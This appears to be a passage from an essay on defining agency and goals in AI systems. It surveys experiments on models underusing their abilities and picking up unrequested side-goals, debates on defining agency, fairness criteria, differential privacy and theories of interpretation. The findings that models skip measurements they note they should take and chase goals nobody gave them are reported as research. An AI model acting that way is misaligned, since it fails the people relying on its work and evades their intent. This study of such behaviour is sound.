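In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that carefully every time. Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters, careful measurement would allow 17, and the model's towers average 16.5. The model gained 1.5 of the 2 centimeters it could have gained over random, so its score is 0.75.

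They tested eight models in March and April 2025, and on this task none clearly made full use of its abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

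We can compare this score with MacDermott and colleagues' 2024 measure by applying both to the mouse that chooses between left and right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, so a mouse that chooses at random averages 0.

| Mouse | 2024 score | Score relative to ability |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
| Goes toward it 80% of the time, but could always find it | 0.19 | 0.6 |
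| Goes toward it 80% of the time because its sense of smell allows no better | 0.19 | 1 |
| Always goes away from it, but could always find it | 0.69 | −1 |

The 2024 score measures how well a goal predicts behavior, so it gives the same result for the two middle mice, the careless one and the one with a poor sense of smell. The later score distinguishes them. Neither score is a mistake, because an observer who wants to predict a mouse's next move doesn't need to know why it sometimes goes the wrong way.

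The score relative to ability is limited because it assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones, and because it covers only the goal in the instructions. As Everitt and colleagues note, a model may also have learned to keep its answers short, so a low score could mean that it is pursuing that goal instead. Finding a goal that nobody gave the model would require a different test.

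### Looking inside a model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish a model that isn't pursuing a goal from one that is pursuing it with a wrong picture of its surroundings. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, to reach a goal on square grids that were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open fields to mazes. The model saw a text version of the whole grid and moved one square at a time.

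The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

In one variant, the model had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach the goal, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behavior alone doesn't show whether collecting keys had become a minor goal or was merely a habit.

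The researchers also recorded the model's internal activity and trained a small neural network to predict from it what each square contained. The resulting maps were right about 70 to 75% of the time. They usually placed the goal and the model's position close to the correct squares, but were less reliable about walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on these maps. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

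This is a promising way to interpret mistakes, but the evidence is not yet strong. There are only four possible moves, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fit the real grid better than the maps, perhaps because each map reduced a blurred position to a single square. Directly changing the model's internal activity also did not reliably change what it did. A model that has just read a grid would probably encode the goal square's location whether or not it was trying to get there.

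The researchers could also partly predict the model's next moves from its activity. A decoder using activity from just after the model had reasoned about the grid predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A decoder using activity from before the reasoning predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the activity contained some information about a plan, though not much about its later steps.

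### One core concept or several definitions

Adam Shimi, who co-wrote the 2021 review, disagreed with Richard Ngo about how to choose between such approaches. Shimi had considered starting from the arguments that AI is dangerous and asking what they require of goal-directedness. One such argument is that a goal-directed system will try to improve its own abilities. Shimi found that this relied only on the idea that such a system does what clearly helps it reach its goals, which was the idea that needed clarifying. Shimi therefore preferred to start with intuitions about goal-directedness and test the resulting definition against the arguments later.

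Ngo replied that we shouldn't expect a formal definition of agency, just as there isn't one for tables or democracy. In this view, agency is a loose cluster of traits, and researchers should ask which ones are useful to include and how they interact. Ngo suggested looking for the kinds of thinking that dangerous AI systems would share, such as making long-term plans, and then for traits that add a lot of danger but little capability. Developers could try to train systems without those traits, and they wouldn't need a general definition of "agent" to do so.

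Shimi agreed with much of this but thought there was probably a core concept that one could adapt to each use. Shimi's model was Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who has written about knowledge and causation. Halpern starts from a central idea and adjusts it to the problem, even if the result looks odd in ordinary language. Shimi expected that finding the core first would be more efficient than starting again for each problem.

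The comparison to democracy is less discouraging than Ngo suggests, because a concept with no single formal definition can still have several useful ones. Some political scientists define democracy as competitive elections because researchers can apply that rule consistently to many countries. This definition leaves out much of what people value in a democracy, but it is exact enough to count democracies and compare them over time.

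The work on agency so far fits this pattern. Richens and colleagues needed a minimum level of success across many goals, Everitt and colleagues needed a comparison between performance and ability, and courts may need neither. A single definition would not serve some of these uses, and no one has shown what would compensate for that. Shimi's core concept might still exist, since most of these proposals involve behavior that tends to bring about some outcome. But that concept is too general to determine whether a mouse with a poor sense of smell deserves a high score or a low one.

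The main risk of having several definitions is that people will prove something about one and apply it to another. The theorem about world models doesn't apply to a coding assistant just because its developer calls it an agent. Someone would first have to test whether the assistant succeeds at long sequences of goals. Bengio and colleagues come closest to needing one definition for everything, because they want to rule out hidden agency of any kind. Even their definition could leave out the mouse and the thermostat, as long as it covered every system capable of serious harm.

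## Whether agency is a normative or interpretive concept

A concept is normative if applying it depends on what ought to be. To call a grading system fair, for instance, is partly to say that it treats students as they ought to be treated. A concept is interpretive if applying it depends on the best overall reading of a system. For example, whether a word in an unfamiliar language means "rain" depends on how well that translation fits everything else its speakers say and do. Calculability by rule is neither normative nor interpretive, because whether a clerk can calculate a function by rule doesn't depend on whether the result is good or on how an observer chooses to read the clerk's behavior.

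Normative and interpretive concepts may resist explication for different reasons. People can agree on every fact about a grading system and still disagree about whether it is fair, and an exact definition of "fair" that takes one side won't persuade the other. With an interpretive concept, several readings may fit all the facts, and someone has to say what makes one reading better. If "agent" or "goal" is either kind of concept, a cleverer definition may not be enough.

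### Fairness in risk scores

Some US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS labeled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants labeled high risk went on to reoffend.

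Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how they could be, using an identity that holds for any label of this kind:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the predictive value, the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend. FNR is the miss rate, the share of reoffenders labeled low risk, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labeled high risk.

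Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and that in both the predictive value is 0.8 and the miss rate 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labeled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone labeled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders labeled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

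People who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high risk in group A as in group B. To raise group B's false-positive rate to 0.20 without changing its miss rate, the program would have to label 160 of the group's 800 non-reoffenders high risk. But then only half of the people labeled high risk in group B would reoffend, compared with 80% in group A.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal predictive values and equal miss rates, the identity makes the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual miss rates differed, which widened the gap. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for numerical scores. If each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, the average scores of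 reoffenders and of non-reoffenders can't both be equal across the groups unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

All these criteria are exact, and anyone with the data can check them. The dispute is about which one should govern. A judge may want to know how likely a person labeled high risk is to reoffend, which is Northpointe's criterion. A defendant who doesn't intend to reoffend may care more about the chance of being labeled high risk anyway. Chouldechova also considers requiring the program to label equal shares of both groups high risk, and finds this suitable for hiring or college admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that such disputes are about values, though they look like technical disagreements about measurement, and that expressing them mathematically makes them harder for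 the people most affected to follow.

The conflict may be milder in practice than the theorems suggest. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying the conflicting criteria at once. Someone still has to decide how close is close enough. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, all the differences can be small only if the predictions are very accurate or the program labels hardly anyone high risk.

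Adding more criteria doesn't help much. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that if the data on two groups differ at all, a program can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another. Their criteria include comparisons of almost any quantity computed from the data, however trivial, so the further difference the theorem guarantees may not be unjust. Deciding which differences matter takes a moral judgment.

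Matsui Smola and Smola trace the dispute to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed incompatible definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests. These definitions conflict over ordinary populations because base rates are rarely equal across groups, whereas the definitions of dimension agree on every subset of ordinary space and differ only in exotic spaces.

### The strand of privacy that became exact

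Privacy is normative too, and people disagree about what it requires. Yet one part of it has a successful exact definition, which grew out of a practical problem. Hospitals and census offices want to publish statistics without exposing individuals, but anonymized records can still expose people. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe how someone identified the governor of Massachusetts in "anonymized" medical records by matching them with voter registrations. Publishing only totals isn't safe either. Anyone who learns how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it, can subtract to find out whether Mr. X has it.

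Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what gets published. Let M be a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a database into an output. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, for example, one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.1.

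A survey about drug use could meet this condition by having each person toss a coin in secret. After heads they answer truthfully, and after tails they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user then says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Researchers learn little from a single "yes", but they can still estimate the fraction f of people who use drugs. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + f/2, so 40% "yes" answers suggest that f is about 30%.

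This definition covers only part of what people mean by privacy. Dwork and Roth imagine a study showing that smoking causes cancer, after which an insurer raises a smoker's premiums. Their definition counts only what the smoker's participation adds, so the study did not violate his privacy, because it would have reached the same conclusion without his record.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, where the norms of a setting, such as medicine, determine what is appropriate. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) explains that, under this theory, a doctor who betrays a patient's confidence violates privacy, but so does anything that prevents patients from telling their doctors about their health. The formula for differential privacy does not refer to doctors or norms. *Centering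 Policy and Practice* (2024) remarks that this abstractness makes the theory of differential privacy easier but makes it harder to use in practice.

Even so, NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully. The definition leaves a normative question open. A smaller ε protects people better but makes the statistics less accurate, and no theorem determines how much protection people are owed, though everyone can agree on what choosing a particular ε means.

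Differential privacy also had an advantage over the definitions of fairness, because adopting it doesn't prevent anyone from protecting other kinds of privacy. A hospital that adopts it can still forbid its doctors to gossip about patients, so people who care about that kind of privacy have little reason to oppose the definition. The definitions of fairness conflict with each other, so a court can't use the same risk score to satisfy both Northpointe's definition and ProPublica's.

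### Assigning beliefs and desires together

Suppose a neighbor leaves home with an umbrella. The neighbor may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want some shade. An observer can infer either the belief or the desire only by assuming the other.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs, desires and the meanings of their words together. The interpreter must assume that the person is largely rational, believing mostly what the evidence supports and acting sensibly in light of those beliefs, because otherwise almost any combination of beliefs and desires would fit almost any behavior. Davidson thought that this norm of rationality had no counterpart in physics, and concluded that no strict laws could connect beliefs and desires with physical states. If he was right, no purely physical definition could exactly reproduce our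 judgments about what people want.

Dennett's intentional stance has a similar basis, and critics worried that it made beliefs and desires a matter of taste. Dennett replied in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if using it describes the data more briefly than listing every item. Someone who treats a chess computer as trying to win can predict most of its moves with far less work than by tracing its circuits. The predictions sometimes fail, but it is a fact about the computer that they take less work. Dennett accepted that two interpretations of a person might do about equally well, each with its own errors, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them correct.

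### One pattern, many mechanisms

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett proposes a stricter condition. We may explain behavior by a goal only if the goal unites a range of cases that no single mechanism covers. A thermostat fails this condition because "it tries to keep the room near 68 degrees" covers the same cases as "its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70." Bennett thinks that we should then prefer the mechanical description, and that the talk of goals, however stimulating, is false.

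An animal looking for food, by contrast, runs, digs, climbs or keeps still in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. In each case the animal had evidence that some movement would get it food, and made that movement, but no one kind of stimulus or movement is common to all the cases. Attributing this goal to the animal also supports predictions that are hard to make in any other way, such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

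The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this view, a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be trying to catch them. Bennett replied that it depends on what triggers the behavior. If one kind of stimulus always triggers the same flick of the tongue, few people would insist that the creature has a goal once they learned this. A creature that responds to many different clues meets the condition even if it always makes the same movement. Bennett regards talk of goals in intermediate cases as permissible but not very good.

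The condition also helps decide which goal an animal has. In some species, a monkey that sees a leopard gives a cry, and the others climb trees. The caller may want the others to climb, or to believe that there is a leopard nearby. If monkeys also give the cry when all the others are already in trees, the first goal doesn't cover those cases, and the second becomes more plausible.

The condition is harder to apply to a language model, whose inputs and outputs are all text. If text counts as one kind of stimulus and one kind of response, no language model could have a goal. But Bennett groups stimuli together only if they differ in a few adjustable respects, such as the distance and direction of a fly, and two requests for the same file can differ in far more ways. So a model that obtained the file by several quite different routes would probably meet the condition, though Bennett gives no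 rule for counting routes.

### The same behavior with the opposite goal

Davidson's claim that behavior alone does not settle what someone wants has an exact counterpart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. More observation can't help this observer. The argument then goes as follows:

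1. Call the person's complete behavior π. To explain it, the observer needs a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) explains the behavior if p(R) = π.
2. For any planner p, there is a reversed planner −p that does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R).
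3. It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The reversed planner with the reversed reward explains exactly the same behavior.
4. One might hope that the correct explanation is simpler, in the sense that a shorter computer program can express it. But one can turn a program for the first pair into a program for the second by adding two minus signs, so simplicity doesn't choose between them.

For example, a mouse that heads for the cheese in every maze may want cheese and always choose the best move, or it may hate cheese and always choose the worst. A robot trying to help the mouse would take the cheese away if it accepted the second explanation.

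Simplicity may even favor bad explanations. One such explanation uses a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. Another uses a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a version of Shah's construction as the reward function. Both are hardly longer than a description of the behavior itself. A realistic explanation has to specify the strength of every bias, such as how much the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for wine or chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that such an explanation is longer.

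Dennett's standard avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require an exact fit. "The mouse wants cheese and usually finds it" is brief and mostly right, even without a list of the mouse's mistakes. But "the mouse hates cheese and usually fails to avoid it" is just as brief and accurate.

People nonetheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. One plausible assumption is that people's actions tend to serve their desires rather than defeat them. This excludes the reversed planner and is close to Davidson's norm of rationality. It doesn't exclude a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what he or she does. To exclude that possibility, we also need an assumption about what people are likely to want.

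People no longer share these assumptions in harder cases. When psychologists asked people about Allais's choices between gambles, the people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who has to separate a person's desires from their mistakes would reach different conclusions depending on whom the observer asked.

### Evidence from inside the system

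Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behavior, but their appendix suggests also looking at how the agent makes decisions. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his is stronger. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose. But we would first have to know which parts of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob.

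In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis changed Davidson's problem by giving the interpreter all the physical facts about a person, not just behavior. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks that AI makes the task more realistic, since we can inspect and alter nearly everything inside a neural network. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from its internal activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activity to encode a white piece in place of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence than behavior alone that the network represents the board.

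Goals are harder to find in this way. To train a probe, researchers need examples whose answers they already know. They can check the state of an Othello board directly but not a system's goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to them. A system's goals may also depend on things outside it. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Someone who inspected its brain would find a search for yellow things, and would have to examine its surroundings and history to learn that it was after cheese.

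Internal evidence by itself also doesn't exclude the reversed mouse. A programmer can make a robot choose the move with the highest score or the move with the lowest cost. The two programs contain opposite numbers, but nobody would conclude that one robot likes cheese and the other hates it. We call a number a cost because the program minimizes it. Chalmers accepts a general principle of this kind, that a system desires something, roughly, when its actions would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This is plausibly part of what the words "belief" and "desire" mean.

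If so, saying that the successful mouse hates cheese misuses the word "hates", and Armstrong and Mindermann's third step does not produce a rival theory of the mouse. This seems right for mice and simple robots, but it settles less about people, who often act against what they want. Someone who smokes every day may sincerely want to stop, so the principle has to allow exceptions, and it does not specify how many.

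Chalmers doesn't expect one correct answer to every question of this kind. He allows that a thermostat has a goal in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind, whereas Bennett denies that it has a goal at all. Chalmers thinks there are several notions close to "belief" and "desire", that disputes about which one deserves the name are partly verbal, and that researchers may need to design better categories. Designing them would be explication in Carnap's sense, with several explicata for one explicandum.

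### Making the interpretation exact

If ascribing a goal always involves an interpreter, one could define exactly what the interpreter does. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any inputs, but not what is inside it. Without regard to the system's real surroundings, the theorist invents an environment for it and an event that counts as success. If no other behavior would make that event more likely to happen at least once in that environment, the theorist may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants the event to happen.

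The invented environment represents the belief and the goal together, and an example based on theirs shows why the two can't always be separated. A robot has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X. Otherwise it enters room Y, which looks the same. Pressing button A would bring success in X, and pressing B would bring success in Y. A second success is worth nothing, so the robot should press B, which helps if the first step failed.

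When the robot presses B, the theorist can describe it either as certain that it is in room Y, or as 90% confident that it is in room X but expecting to gain nothing more there. The two descriptions attribute very different beliefs to the robot, paired with different goals, and no behavior could distinguish between them.

McGregor and colleagues proved that the first kind of description stays consistent over time. If a system's behavior is optimal for some belief and goal now, then after its next observation its behavior will be optimal for an updated belief. The update applies Bayes' theorem to the observation and the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. This result can fail for systems that are optimal only given a limited memory. The formal version therefore gives a definite rule for how an interpretation must change, which Dennett's informal account does not.

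But the framework excludes no system, because all behavior is equally good in an environment where success is impossible, so every system has at least one permissible interpretation. One could instead require that the system's behavior be the only optimal behavior in some environment. McGregor and colleagues proved that the systems that meet this requirement are exactly those whose behavior involves no chance, including a rock. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), therefore questions whether one can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents by asking if their behavior is optimal for some task, as Orseau and colleagues tried to do.

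McGregor and colleagues don't propose this as a definition of "agent", and it would fail on the clearest cases if they did. They ask what it means to treat something as if it were an agent, and leave open whether real agents need something more. They have explicated the relation between a system's behavior and an interpretation of it. This replaces the question "Is this an agent?" with "Which interpretations does its behavior allow?", which changes the subject by Strawson's standard.

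Differential privacy also replaced a question about what others may know with one about a procedure for publishing data. But it rules out most procedures, which is why a census office can use it. To be comparably useful for classifying systems, the formal intentional stance would need a standard for judging which interpretations of a system are better. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have one, and suspect that it will come from studying systems with limited memory and computing power. Bennett's condition is another candidate, if someone can define "one mechanism" exactly.

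### Comparing agency with fairness and privacy

Some questions about agents, such as how often a mouse finds the cheese, are neither normative nor interpretive. Most of the technical disagreement about agency also differs from the dispute over fairness. Criteria of fairness apply to the same decision, and Chouldechova's identity shows that satisfying one means violating another. Measures of agency can describe the same system without forcing such a choice. For example, a thermostat can score high on goal-directedness and also be unable to adapt.

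"Agent" begins to resemble "fairness" when something important depends on how the word is applied. If a law made companies liable for whatever their "agents" do, people arguing over which programs are agents would largely be arguing over who ought to pay. The question of what a person really wants can be similar. People who know all the same facts about a smoker may disagree about whether a device that serves the smoker's goals should order more cigarettes or hide them, because they disagree about how much weight to give a considered wish to stop.

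Definitions of agency designed for particular purposes are more like differential privacy. Richens and colleagues defined one part of agency, reliable success at many goals, and let the user choose the failure rate δ, much as a census office chooses ε. Everitt and colleagues defined another part, a model's use of its abilities. Both definitions leave researchers free to study the rest of agency. Differential privacy had a better starting point, though, because its designers knew of specific attacks that any good definition had to stop. People with different ideas of privacy could agree that identifying a governor's medical records was a failure. Researchers who want a definition of agency for safety could likewise start with recorded cases of systems pursuing something nobody had asked for.

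Unlike judging fairness, deciding whether a mouse wants cheese takes no moral judgment, only the assumption that the mouse acts more or less sensibly from its own point of view. But unlike the strands of privacy, the mouse's goal can't be isolated, because we assign goals and beliefs together, and a different assumption about its beliefs would change the goal we infer from the same behavior. This is less of a problem when we have independent evidence about the beliefs, for instance because the mouse can plainly see the cheese, or because a probe has recovered a network's representation of the board. Once the beliefs are fixed, far fewer goals fit what the system does, and experiments can distinguish many of those that remain.
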